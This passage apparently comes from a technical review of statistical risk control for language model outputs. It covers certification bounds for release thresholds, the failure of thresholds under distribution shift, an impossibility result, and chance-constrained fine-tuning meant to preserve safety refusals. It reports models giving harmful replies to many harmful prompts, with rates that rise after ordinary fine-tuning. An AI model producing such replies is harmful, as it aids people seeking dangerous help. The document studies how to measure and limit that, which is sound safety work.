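With δ = 10% and no errors, Hoeffding's bound requires 150 answers to certify a limit of 10% and 600 to certify 5%. The JSON task had only 360 calibration answers, so this bound could not certify 5% even if the model made no errors. The second bound, empirical Bernstein, has a smaller margin when the losses vary little, plus a correction for small samples. The third is a betting test like CSA's, applied to a fixed calibration set.

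As with the medical filter, the search starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can then pass only if the first unsafe one tested also passes, so each test can use the full δ, whereas CSA has to divide its δ among 15 thresholds.

Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 combinations, Bernstein's 72 and the betting test 80. Of the betting test's 80, 72 were in JSON extraction, where the average loss was only about 3%, and 8 were among the 628 combinations in the other three tasks. Over five random splits of the data, only one of the betting test's 409 certified settings exceeded its limit on test data.

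Hoeffding's bound can do better than the others when the limit is looser. In one case with a limit of 30%, 21.6% of 222 released calibration answers were wrong. Hoeffding's upper bound was 29.8%, which is within the limit, but Bernstein's small-sample correction raised its bound to 31.6%. The betting test also failed. Kotte therefore recommends keeping both Hoeffding's bound and the betting test available.

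### When the questions change

These certificates assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Kotte set thresholds on one data set and applied them to another, for example from news reports to social media. In all 16 transfers, the average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%, compared with a limit of 10%. With fixed thresholds, the loss exceeded the limit in 14 transfers, and in the other two the system released almost nothing.

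The first remedy Kotte tried adjusts the threshold after every question:

$$q_t = q_{t-1} + \gamma\,(\alpha - \ell_t),$$

where γ is a step size and ℓ_t is the loss if the system released the answer and 0 if it withheld it. This rule also exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers, at each of seven step sizes. But as printed, the update has the wrong sign. In this study a high score means confidence, and the system releases answers that score at or above q. An error therefore lowers the threshold, and the system releases more. The results fit this explanation. In one transfer the system released 99% of its outputs, with an average loss of 53%, while in two others it withheld everything. The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds.

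Reversing the sign would still not be enough, because the rule is meant to keep the loss per question near α, not the loss per released answer.

The second remedy is a monitor closely related to CSA. It checks withheld answers too, and it releases an answer only at thresholds whose average loss so far has an anytime-valid upper bound of at most α. It had no violations in the 16 transfers because it withheld everything. On easier data it released between 65% and 97% of outputs. The 97% came from a task with a limit of 40% and an average loss of about 26%, where releasing everything would also have met the limit.

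Kotte explains the contrast with an impossibility result: a system that learns only from released answers and has to cope with arbitrary changes cannot guarantee that its running average loss always stays within α unless it releases nothing. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first release and makes that answer wrong, so the average loss is immediately 100%.

The proof doesn't use the restriction on feedback. A system that also checks withheld answers still has to release an answer before it sees the result, so the same adversary argument applies. Checking withheld answers is valuable because it lets a system gather evidence before it takes any risk, but it can't protect against a sudden change. The monitor's theorem bounds the average risk so far at a fixed threshold, which doesn't bound the risk of the next answer if the questions can change arbitrarily. CSA's theorem avoids the impossibility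 result by adding a term for early failures and assuming that safe thresholds stay safe.

### Training that reduces harm without bounding it

Training can make a model less harmful, but a limit imposed during training may not hold for what the model later writes. Fine-tuning a model on a new task can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) try to prevent this with a chance constraint, which limits how often violations occur instead of their average size.

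Their method uses a fixed set of prompts with safe responses. Let Δ_i be the increase in −ln(probability of safe response i) since before the fine-tuning. The constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \Delta_i > 0.1\,\} \le 5\%.$$

An increase of Δ = 0.1 means the safe response has become about 10% less likely. Because this count changes in jumps, the method replaces it with a smooth upper estimate in which a response counts as 0 if its probability has not fallen, 0.5 at Δ = 0.05, and 1 at Δ = 0.1. At each training step, the method changes the usual update only as much as needed to keep the estimate from rising too fast.

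A model that starts within the constraint stays within it if the calculations are exact and the steps are infinitely small. Real training estimates the constraint from small random batches, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the resulting noise can cause violations. Even a perfectly enforced constraint would limit only the probabilities of the stored responses, not how often the model writes something harmful in reply to a new prompt.

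The researchers measured that rate separately, on 700 new harmful prompts, after fine-tuning on data in which half the examples were harmful. Another model judged the replies. In the runs that used a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful replies to 35.0% of the prompts before fine-tuning, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.0% after fine-tuning with the constraint. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 78.6% before fine-tuning, 91.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.6% with the constraint. The constraint largely preserved each model's earlier behaviour, including Llama's high rate of harmful replies. It also made learning harder in some cases. On school mathematics, Qwen solved 63.3% of problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.7% with the constraint.

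So a 5% limit in training did not prevent harmful replies to more than three quarters of the test prompts. By Kotte's formula, an operator of the Llama model would have to withhold at least 75% of its replies to those prompts to bring the harmful share of the released replies down to 10%.
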